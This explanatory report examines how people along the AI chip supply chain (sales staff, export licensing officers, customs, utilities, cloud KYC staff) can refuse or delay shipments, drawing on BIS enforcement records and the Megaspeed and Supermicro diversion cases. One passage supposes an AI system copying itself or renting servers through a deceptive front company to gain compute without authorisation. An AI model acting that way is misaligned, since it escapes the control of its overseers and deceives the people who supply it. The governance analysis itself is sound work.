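# Human chokepoints in chip shipments, data-centre construction and cloud access as a lever for governing AI

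## What is a human chokepoint in the AI supply chain?

A human chokepoint in the AI supply chain is a step that chips, or the computing power they supply, cannot get past unless a person acts or approves. AI systems run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Before a chip can be used there, people have to sell it, license its export, ship it, install it and connect it to power. These steps matter for governing AI because a person who must act can also refuse. How much control this gives depends on what the person can observe and how quickly someone else could do the job.

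People in the field call computing power "compute". Vipra and Myers West (2023) point out in *Computational Power and AI*, a primer for the AI Now Institute, that the word can mean the number of calculations a task needs, the chips alone, or the whole stack of hardware and software. For governance, the relevant meaning is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, together with the chips that supply it.

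### Why hardware is easier to govern than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave an early full statement of the case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They start by contrasting chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which are information that others can copy at almost no cost once somebody has published or stolen it. A chip is a physical object, and while one company is using its capacity, nobody else can use it.

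On their account, four properties follow, including detectability, excludability and quantifiability. Large AI installations are detectable because they fill buildings the size of several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, in the crudest case by unplugging its network or power supply. They are quantifiable because their number can be estimated from the power they draw. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2023, draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so an inspector who finds 25 megawatts going into such servers can infer that they hold roughly 20,000 chips.

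The last property is that very few firms make the chips or the machines needed to produce them. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips above 90 per cent. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML built. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a monitor of AI chip production would need to watch fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

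Sastry and colleagues list several limits to this argument. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. A finished model also needs far less compute to run than it took to train, so someone can hide a single copy on a modest number of machines. Control over hardware therefore mostly gives control over training large systems and offering them to millions of users, and much less over a copy that has already escaped.

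### One batch of servers, step by step

Suppose a cloud company orders a thousand AI servers for a new data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Such an order would go through the usual steps.

The supply chain begins with the chip designer, say Nvidia, whose sales and compliance staff can refuse an order. They often deal only with the next buyer in line, which limits what they can verify. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, in its fiscal 2026 accounts, lists distributors, server makers, cloud firms, AI developers and system integrators among its direct customers. The company estimated that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe, so a salesperson who sees a Taiwanese buyer on an invoice can infer little about where the chips will run.

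A foundry then makes the silicon. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as its foundries, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble, test and package the finished products. Few people elsewhere have the foundry engineers' skills, so a walkout would hurt production. But the engineers make wafers for Nvidia and have no particular reason to know who will own the servers, so they can do little more than delay production. The technicians who service the foundry's machines are in a similar position, except that a government may control their visits. Vipra and Myers West reported in 2023 that ASML could not repair certain controlled equipment in China without the Dutch government's approval.

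Server makers mount the chips on boards and build the boards into racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes this part of the chain as much harder to trace than design or fabrication, because it involves so many components and some of the work happens in countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. Assembly workers can slow a batch down. The server maker's order staff can ask where an order is going and refuse it, as can a distributor or a system integrator, the firm that puts a complete installation together for the buyer. Distributors and integrators are the commercial parties best placed to know the real customer, but they are also among the easiest to replace with a competitor.

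To cross a border, the servers may need an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a given destination or user. According to Nvidia's report, in October 2023 the US government began requiring licences to send chips above certain performance thresholds to a group of countries that includes the Emirates. A licensing officer at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, can refuse an application or attach conditions, which can involve more people. In February 2026 the US government licensed small shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, on condition that each chip first pass an inspection in the United States, which exposed it to a 25 per cent import tariff. Chinese officials could also stop the sale. At the time of its annual report, Nvidia had earned nothing under that licence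 and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

A freight forwarder is a company that books transport and prepares the shipping papers. Its clerk can refuse a booking or query an address that does not match the buyer. Customs officers can open the crates. Both start from what the shipper has declared, which is a weakness if the shipper is lying.

Planning officials can block a data centre by refusing a permit, while electricians and pipefitters can mostly only delay it. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and found that each year of delay cost about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. They estimate that getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the Emirates, leaving aside possible delays from the war in Iran,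 compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The chips are the most expensive equipment and usually arrive near the end of construction, so a stoppage in the early months delays the building while the chips can still be sent elsewhere.

The building needs electricity. Before it can draw power from the grid, the grid operator must approve and physically connect it, a process called interconnection. The utility's engineers can withhold the connection until the network can carry the load. A developer who cannot wait may generate power on site, an option that Phillips-Robins and colleagues include in their estimates of build times. Engineers then commission the data centre by testing the power, cooling, network and servers and switching them on. An engineer can refuse to sign off an unsafe system. During commissioning, a technician who has the order can also check the machines' serial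 numbers against it. This is one of the few points at which someone sees both the paperwork and the machines.

Finally, the cloud company rents out the servers. Provisioning means giving a customer access to a stated amount of cloud computing power. Before that, staff may carry out a know-your-customer (KYC) check to verify who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. They can refuse the customer or cut it off later. But a customer may also get access without staff knowing. NIST, the US standards institute, includes "on-demand self-service" in its definition of cloud computing, meaning that customers obtain capacity automatically, without dealing with anyone at the provider. A person is involved at this step only if the company or the law requires it.

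| Step | Who must act | What they can do | Likely substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Designer's sales and compliance staff | Refuse; verify the direct buyer | Distributor's stock; a rival's chip |
| Foundry | Process engineers, machine technicians | Delay | Other trained staff; very few other plants |
| Server assembly | Order desk; assembly workers | Desk: refuse, verify. Workers: delay | Another manufacturer |
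| Distribution | Reseller's or integrator's account manager | Refuse; verify the end user | Another reseller |
| Export licence | Licensing officer | Refuse; set conditions | A superior who overrules; a false destination |
| Freight | Forwarder's clerk | Refuse; verify papers | Another forwarder |
| Customs | Customs officer | Detain; inspect | Another port |
| Construction | Planning official; building trades | Official: refuse. Trades: delay | Another site; other contractors |
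| Interconnection | Utility's engineers | Refuse or delay | On-site generation |
| Commissioning | Test engineers, technicians | Refuse sign-off; verify equipment | Outside contractors |
| Cloud account | KYC and account staff | Refuse; verify; cut off | Another provider; automatic provisioning |

### Scarce firms and necessary people

Only a few companies lie along that path, but this does not by itself mean that the people who work at them are powerful.

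A supply-chain chokepoint exists where few firms can supply something. The most detailed map of such points is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which uses relationships between organisations extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. It measures concentration by squaring each organisation's share of all the reported relationships and adding up the squares. A score of 1 would mean that one organisation held every relationship, and dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal-sized organisations that would produce it. Compute and hardware was the most concentrated part of the network examined, with a score of 0.054, so its 740 organisations are about as concentrated as 18 equal-sized ones would be. The shares count reported relationships without weighting them by sales, and Cen and colleagues think concentration would be even higher if measured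 by revenue.

They also analysed organisations, not the individual people who matter for a human chokepoint. TSMC may be close to irreplaceable, but that does not mean any one of its engineers is, and the firm's leverage belongs to whoever can give it orders. Conversely, an individual can be hard to bypass even when there are many similar organisations. The world has many planning offices, but a data centre on a given plot needs consent from the one with jurisdiction there, and perhaps from a single official within it. There are many freight forwarders, but the clerk who notices an odd address may be the only person who ever compares the two documents.

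A step in the supply chain can have few suppliers, need a person to carry it out, or both. The two features work best together. If few firms supply something, a customer refused by one has few others to try, so a careful employee's refusal has a chance of stopping that customer.

### Two kinds of refusal

An authorised refusal is one that a person's job or the law empowers them to make. For example, a compliance officer at a server maker is doing her job when she holds an order because the buyer will not name the site where the machines will run. If she is right, her manager should back her.

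In an unauthorised refusal, a worker withholds labour or approval against the employer's instructions. For example, a technician might refuse his manager's instruction to install those same servers because he objects to what the owner intends to do with them. He has no power to stop the installation, so he can only stop taking part and hope that his absence causes problems for his employer or that others join him.

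Sastry and colleagues touch on this possibility in a footnote. They regard human talent as a poor target for regulation because it is hard to measure and rightly protected by civil liberties, but they add that talent can be a means of governance. Their example is the protest by Google employees against Project Maven, a US military AI contract from which Google then withdrew. The precedent is useful but imperfect, because the protesters changed the minds of Google's managers rather than physically preventing the work. They also belonged to a workforce that Google was keen to keep, and a contractor's cabling crew cannot count on being valued in the same way.

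An authorised refusal tends to fail when someone deceives or overrules the checker, or writes the rules so that she has no grounds to object. An unauthorised one tends to fail when the employer finds a replacement, or when the worker backs down for fear of losing the job.

### What a refusal could be for

The least controversial use of a human chokepoint is to enforce a rule. A legislature or an agency decides that certain buyers may not have certain chips, or that certain developers need a licence, and people in the supply chain apply the decision. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies do this for AI regulation, much as airlines verify passengers' identities and deny boarding. The companies would keep records, verify customers and, in some cases, refuse to serve a developer without the required licence. Some AI developers run their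 own data centres, so no outside supplier can refuse them. Heim and colleagues therefore want the duties to cover computing power that a company provides to itself.

A refusal might also check an employer or a government that is abusing AI, for instance by building a system to track its political opponents. Authorised refusal is weakest here, because the abuser may well be the one who grants the authority. A licensing officer cannot be expected to block her own government's project. Unless the law gives some official real independence, only unauthorised refusal remains, which is risky for the worker and leaves open who decides what counts as abuse. Using refusals to check abuse can also conflict with using them to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues warn that governing compute can concentrate power, and a system of authorised refusals that works smoothly gives more power to whoever controls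 it, good or bad.

The third use is to deny hardware to an AI system that has begun to copy itself or acquire resources without authorisation. Heim and colleagues list disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm as one thing a cloud provider might do. Employer and employee would normally agree that such a system should be stopped, so the obstacle is noticing it rather than having the authority to act. An AI system might rent servers through an ordinary-looking company with a valid means of payment, and the account manager would have to recognise the deception. A system that broke into other people's machines would not deal with sales staff, so only someone able to disconnect those machines could help.

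### Reliable, visible, hard to replace

Any of these people can refuse on a good day. Three tests help to tell whether the refusal would count for anything.

A person's refusal is reliable if they refuse when it is warranted, even under pressure or when told a convincing lie, and do not refuse at random. A freight forwarder's clerk who has four minutes per booking and earns a bonus for volume does poorly by this standard, however honest he is.

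A refusal is visible if others learn that it happened and why. When a distributor turns away a suspicious buyer and tells nobody, the buyer goes to the next distributor, who has to assess the buyer without knowing about the refusal. If the first distributor tells the authorities or other suppliers, they can take the refusal into account when the buyer tries again.

A chokepoint is hard to replace if the hardware cannot easily go round it. Substitutability is the ease with which another person, firm, route or machine can take the refuser's place, and it often decides whether a refusal works. The substitute may be a different crew, a different port, a gas turbine behind the data centre or, increasingly, software that approves orders by itself. How long the substitute takes to arrive matters as much as whether one exists. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that even a three-month delay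 costs a large American data centre about $178 million.

Few people on the path do well on all three tests. A licensing officer is hard to bypass lawfully and leaves a record of her decision, but she relies on the exporter's own application. A construction crew's walkout is highly visible, but another contractor may replace the crew within weeks.

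## Who can stop a shipment of AI chips?

The seller's employees are best placed to stop an illegal shipment of American AI chips. US export rules make the exporter responsible for classifying the product, checking the customer and deciding whether to apply for a licence. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) look at an order only if the exporter applies or if something about the shipment attracts their attention. Anyone who refuses a shipment as part of this procedure is authorised to do so.

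### What the seller has to check

An engineer or compliance specialist first classifies the product by comparing its technical data with the government's control list. The entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, relies on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Classification is easy for Nvidia's staff, who know what their chips can do, but harder for a foundry making a chip that another company designed. In a January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explained that a designer could misstate a chip's performance and that the foundry's contract might forbid it to study the design file. An earlier warning sign, more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory, also missed chips that had fewer transistors but could exceed the performance threshold. So that foundry staff do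 not have to take an unknown customer's word, a foundry must now presume that certain advanced chips need a licence unless it can rebut this, for example because BIS has approved the designer.

Next, someone in sales or compliance screens the customer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* describes the usual tool, the Consolidated Screening List, which includes the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. A match gives that employee an obvious reason to stop the order.

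A clean result proves much less. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the licence requirement for advanced chips also depends on who owns the buyer. If a company headquartered in China owns a data centre in Malaysia, the exporter needs a licence to ship the chips there. The clerk therefore has to find out who ultimately owns the customer, which a search for the customer's name may not show.

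The blacklist also works only if BIS keeps it up to date. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, noted that BIS had added 465 entries in 2023 but none since 9 October 2025. She cited a Reuters report that BIS had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. BIS had also suspended for a year a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Warren opposes the administration, but the gap in the listings is on the public record. During that gap, even a clerk who did her job perfectly could get no warning about a newly identified smuggler.

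Red-flag review is supposed to catch what the lists miss. A red flag is a sign of possible diversion to an undeclared buyer or country. BIS published 11 new ones for AI chips in May 2025, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*. They include an unknown installation address and a customer who will not say where its parent company is based. An exporter who sees a red flag has to investigate. If the answers are unsatisfactory, it should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

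The compliance officer who does this work has more information than anyone else in the procedure. She has the order history and the correspondence, and she can demand a site address or an ownership chart. She can also hold the whole order before it ships. But she usually cannot visit the site, and her manager may be waiting for the sale.

The fines for approving an order that breaks export rules fall mostly on the company. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). The chip-equipment maker Applied Materials had just agreed to pay the maximum, $252 million, for exports to a blacklisted company. Companies can also be penalised for failing to stop others. Exyte Management paid $1.5 million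 for not preventing transfers to blacklisted companies within a country.

Peters told the committee that these fines were too low to deter violators. To see why he might think so, suppose a seller makes a 10 per cent profit on an order and cares only about money. A fine of twice the order's value would deter the seller only if the chance of paying it were above 5 per cent. With a 50 per cent profit, the chance would have to be above 25 per cent. Peters suggested at the hearing that penalties might begin at four times the transaction's value, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. That would halve both thresholds.

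Individuals can go to prison, and three defendants in the criminal case over diverted Super Micro servers face up to 20 years if convicted. But an employee's liability depends heavily on what she knew. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its "know your customer" guidance, refers to a ban on proceeding with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A compliance officer who believes a customer's convincing lie faces much less personal risk than one who spots the lie and ships anyway.

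### The licence and the journey

If the sale needs a licence, a licensing officer at BIS reviews the application, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State take part in the decision. The officer bases her decision on the exporter's account of the chips, the buyer and the intended use. If she approves a bad application in good faith, she breaks no export rule, so she faces a professional risk rather than a legal one.

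She can also ask for a pre-licence check, in which officials establish whether the buyer is genuine. This is the government's best opportunity to examine a customer before it receives the chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seldom uses it. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts 54 pre-licence checks worldwide. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every check. Many applications presumably concern buyers that officials already know, but officials still usually base their decisions on documents.

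Licensing can delay a sale even when nobody has found anything wrong with it. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 60 in 2024 and, by Warren's figures, 38 in 2023. Her letter cites reports that some routine applications had waited indefinitely, although the law sets a 90-day limit for resolving them or referring them to the president.

Before the goods leave the United States, the exporter or its agent normally files an electronic declaration with the government's Automated Export System. The person filling it in works from the invoice and the earlier classification, and can refuse to file if the papers do not match, but has probably never seen the customer or the chips. Lying on the form is a crime, and BIS's annual report lists a man who received six months of home confinement and a $4,000 fine for a false filing that helped a stolen-car smuggling operation.

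The freight forwarder's clerk handles the same documents and can decline the booking. She too is banned from knowingly proceeding with a violation, but she seldom knows enough for the ban to matter unless the customer asks for something like a strange change of route.

Government officers can hold the cargo. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority of the Office of Export Enforcement* (2014) records that the regulation on clearing exports once named customs officers and postmasters among those who had to ensure compliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) later revised the regulation to focus on its own Office of Export Enforcement. The current version covers that office's staff and any other US officials it designates, who could include customs officers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office's special agents can search and detain goods that are about to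 leave illegally, seize them, and order the return of goods already exported. These agents are law enforcement officers, so a shipper cannot overrule them the way a sales director might overrule a compliance officer.

In fiscal 2025 BIS reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures across all controlled goods, not only chips. Agents cannot open every crate, so they depend on tips, odd declarations or earlier intelligence. American customs officers cannot inspect a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, because it never passes through an American port. US law can still apply to that server, because the law covers certain foreign products made with American technology.

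### Visits after delivery

An end-use check is a visit by officials to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be and are being used as it declared. Apart from the few pre-licence checks, these visits happen after delivery. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how specialists at BIS study shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to choose which shipments to check. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy or consulate, then visits the customer.

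The specialists give each check one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the customer is complying with the licence and the export rules. "Unfavourable" means something is wrong, such as diversion to another user. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the customer would not cooperate or could not be found. After an unfavourable or unverified rating, the specialists must take further steps, such as putting the customer on a watch list or referring the case to investigators.

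An officer who finds servers missing after a shipment has good evidence of diversion but is too late to prevent it. The officer's report can stop the next shipment to the same customer if colleagues act on it, but the auditors found that they often did not. Of 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in the tracking system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results, specialists had failed to put the Chinese parties on the watch list. The system could not send reminders about overdue checks, and managers learned of the problem from the audit.

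In fiscal 2024 BIS made 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong, about one for every 10,000 of the 1.79 million exports there. That ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is, because most of those exports do not need checking. Because AI servers arrive in large batches and need big buildings, a modest number of officers could inspect a large share of the exported chips that matter most if BIS chose its visits well. The audit's evidence on follow-up is more worrying, since a visit is wasted if nobody records the result.

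Published counts of these officers differ. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, asked Congress for money to go from 12 officers to 30, Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported. At the February 2026 hearing Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of the House, said that BIS had been working with "only 11 export control officers" doing checks overseas. In written testimony in July 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) put the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas at 25 and asked for 65. BIS may have hired quickly after Congress gave it more money for 2026, or Kessler may have counted funded posts or a wider group of staff than Kamlager-Dove did. The safest statement is that there were 11 or 12 officers in 2025 and that the latest official figure is 25.

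BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and export control officers made about 88 per cent of them. With 11 or 12 officers, that is around 140 checks each, or nearly three a week, often spread over several countries. At the same rate, 65 officers could make about 9,000 checks a year.

The enforcement unit's funding has also risen, from $87 million in fiscal 2025 to $122 million in 2026. Kessler requested $301 million for 2027, which would take the unit from 299 positions to 669. He told Congress that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026), proposed in June, would require at least 30 officers abroad.

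### Megaspeed and the "no sell" list

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia partner, involved several of these powers. The Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, and The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) examines it in detail.

Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive. That same month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list of companies it will not supply. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed,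 which says that it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls.

On 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's refusal, Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List. Any seller now needs a licence to send them items covered by US export controls, and BIS will review applications under a "presumption of denial", according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba called Apex's listing an error and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

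Nvidia's refusal to sell was at least quick. A company can stop selling to a customer without proving anything in court or publishing a notice, and Nvidia did so about a month after the government asked for its records. Given Nvidia's market share, losing it should also hurt a cloud company more than losing any other supplier.

But a no-sell list binds only the company that keeps it. A distributor with Nvidia servers in stock would have checked the government's blacklist and not found Megaspeed on it. If Nvidia warned its distributors and they obeyed, the refusal may have blocked many more sales than Nvidia's own. Otherwise, Megaspeed could have tried another seller. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because the joint statement does not identify the chips under investigation or how many Megaspeed obtained after June 2025.

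The refusal also did not affect hardware that Megaspeed already had. Its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix held assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). That figure covers all its assets, not just chips, but it suggests that Megaspeed may have bought much of its hardware before anyone refused.

It is also unclear whether Nvidia would have acted on its own. The agencies did not give Nvidia's reasons for the listing, but the order of events suggests that a government inquiry prompted it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later publicly asked whether Nvidia had known who its client was and had seriously tried to avoid selling to shell companies. Nvidia has since formed a committee to oversee export compliance. House Democrats are investigating whether the company influenced the Commerce Department's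 handling of the case.

The licensing officer, who might have asked the same questions earlier, may never have seen Megaspeed's orders. In 2023, BIS did not generally require a licence for chip sales to Singapore unless the buyer's ownership or some other fact triggered the requirement. It did not add a licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil until November 2026, in a rule mainly about remote access to chips, MeriTalk reported. While Megaspeed was buying, it was therefore mostly up to the seller's own staff to refuse the orders.

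The government could have extended the refusal to other suppliers by blacklisting Megaspeed in 2025. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said Commerce still had to explain the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Officials sometimes have good reasons to wait, since a public listing can alert suspects, but publicity seems to have sped up this one. It came about two weeks after news of a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive, and after Bessent and several senators had complained.

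Even the blacklisting of Megaspeed may have left a gap. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, objected that BIS had not applied its special rule for foreign-made products to the company, so chips made abroad might still get through, according to Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). He said the listing had no effect. That may be too strong, because the new country-wide licence requirement could catch some of the same chips, but his objection is a fair warning that a blacklisting's effect depends on its legal wording.

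### When the policy changes

Licensing officers apply a policy they do not choose. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which the previous administration had banned. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports that Commerce then began the licence review that could lead to the first shipments. Two senior Democrats, Warren and Gregory Meeks, objected in a letter to Kessler that the president was "directing you to approve licenses".

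The formal rule followed in January 2026. BIS had reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, but it now considered them case by case if the exporter met certain security, testing and production conditions, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). A licensing officer who could previously refuse an application without finding anything wrong with the particular buyer now needs an objection specific to the case.

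Unusually, the public can see some of the results. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that Commerce had approved about 879,000, or roughly a quarter. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists the main named buyers:

| Chinese company | Chips approved |
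|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. All four companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approvals. Commerce said its licensing followed the January rule, which it described as adding significant national security requirements. Some of the other 2.5 million chips may have been waiting for a decision, so the records do not show that officials turned them down.

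Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, also alleged that two companies named in Nvidia's applications were fronts for smuggling. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), a weaker source than the wire reports, describes the allegation and adds that New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses. It is not clear whether BIS approved any sales through these companies. If it did, a visit before licensing might have been enough to raise suspicion.

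Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals therefore show how much political leaders had permitted, but they are a poor measure of how much computing power China received.

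Political leaders can also tighten the rules. In 2025, BIS restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The government lifted the ban that July, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, but BIS still lists the restriction among its achievements in its annual report. According to the same report, BIS granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, whereas the Biden administration had granted more than 2,100, most of them for the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. When an earlier batch of such licences became public in 2021, BIS objected that a snapshot of approvals could politicise licensing and reveal little about whether the policy worked, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. The objection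 is partly fair, because a count of licences leaves out the conditions attached to them. But without the records, Congress could not have known how much the new policy allowed.

A licensing officer who thinks a new policy is dangerous can record her objections and look hard for faults in an application. If she refuses one that meets the rules, she exceeds her authority, and her superiors can give the file to someone else. They can also remove the licence requirement, so that no officer has to approve the sale. Warren's letter says that by July 2026 BIS had changed the status of the United Arab Emirates so that G42, an Emirati AI company, could receive advanced chips without a licence.

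## Why have human checks on chip shipments been deceived?

Smugglers have deceived the people who check chip shipments mainly by controlling what those people see. A compliance officer judges a buyer largely by its documents, its answers to questions and the equipment it shows her. A dishonest buyer can fake all of these, and in the largest case so far, prosecutors say people at the company selling the chips helped.

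Most of the detail comes from American criminal cases, and the courts have tested only some of it. A grand jury approves an indictment after hearing only the prosecution's side. A guilty plea is much better evidence because the defendant admits the crime in court, but it does not prove that the people accused with him are guilty.

### Supermicro and its best customer

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

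The US Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, which it calls Company-1, acted at the defendants' direction. The company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro between 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and had servers repacked and sent on to China. News reports often give $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled servers, but that figure covers everything Company-1 bought. The only sum the release gives for diversion is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025.

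Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* adds that he had made a deal with prosecutors, the terms of which are not public, and names Alibaba as the recipient of the servers. Alibaba denies this.

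Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported. *Super Micro Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site, gives 2 November as the start of his trial. In the middle of that month, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* still described the American allegations as unproven in court. Chang is a fugitive. Supermicro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant, and its chief executive maintains that the men deceived the company too. So although Sun has admitted to a smuggling conspiracy, the account of each check below is still mostly the prosecutors' version.

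The Supermicro staff who had to approve Company-1's server allocations relied on documents and messages that named Company-1 as the final user. The defendants and Company-1's executives had allegedly made these up together. Reviewers normally look for contradictions between documents, but these would have been consistent because the same people were behind all of them. The senior colleagues best able to vouch for the customer were also allegedly part of the plan.

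The compliance team became suspicious anyway. As Company-1's orders grew, the team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang then worked to get the holds removed. According to passages from the indictment in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, the defendants used encrypted apps to draft false answers to the team's questions and pressed some of its members to authorise shipments.

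If this is right, the team's authorised refusals worked until somebody more powerful intervened. Liaw sat on Supermicro's board, and Company-1 was its eleventh-largest customer, which brought in about $99.7 million. CRN, citing the indictment, gives that figure for one quarter of fiscal 2024, whereas *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) gives it for the whole year. Either way, holding up Company-1's orders would delay substantial revenue.

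There was also a deadline, because new American export restrictions were due to start on 13 May 2025. Gerut quotes Liaw's text to a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A sudden rush of orders might have worried a reviewer, but honest companies also hurry to buy before a rule changes.

### Three inspections

Supermicro's first audit of Company-1 began in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, employed by Supermicro, to do it, and worked with Company-1's executives to manage what the auditor could access. An audit should be harder to fool than a review of paperwork because somebody goes to look, but this one could prove very little if a person under suspicion had chosen the auditor.

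The company planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. By then the real servers had allegedly gone to China, and the defendants had filled rented warehouses with non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. Sun told Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses and had gone smoothly. According to the indictment, Supermicro's compliance worker was off site for part of it, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

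Even an attentive auditor might have passed the replicas if his job was to count boxes and read labels, which confirms only that something resembling the order is in the building. To find out whether the machines are servers, he has to switch some on, preferably ones he picked himself. Counting is more tempting when the purchase is large, and testing all 2,107 machines would take a long time. But testing a random sample of 20 or 30 would have been enough to expose a warehouse full of replicas.

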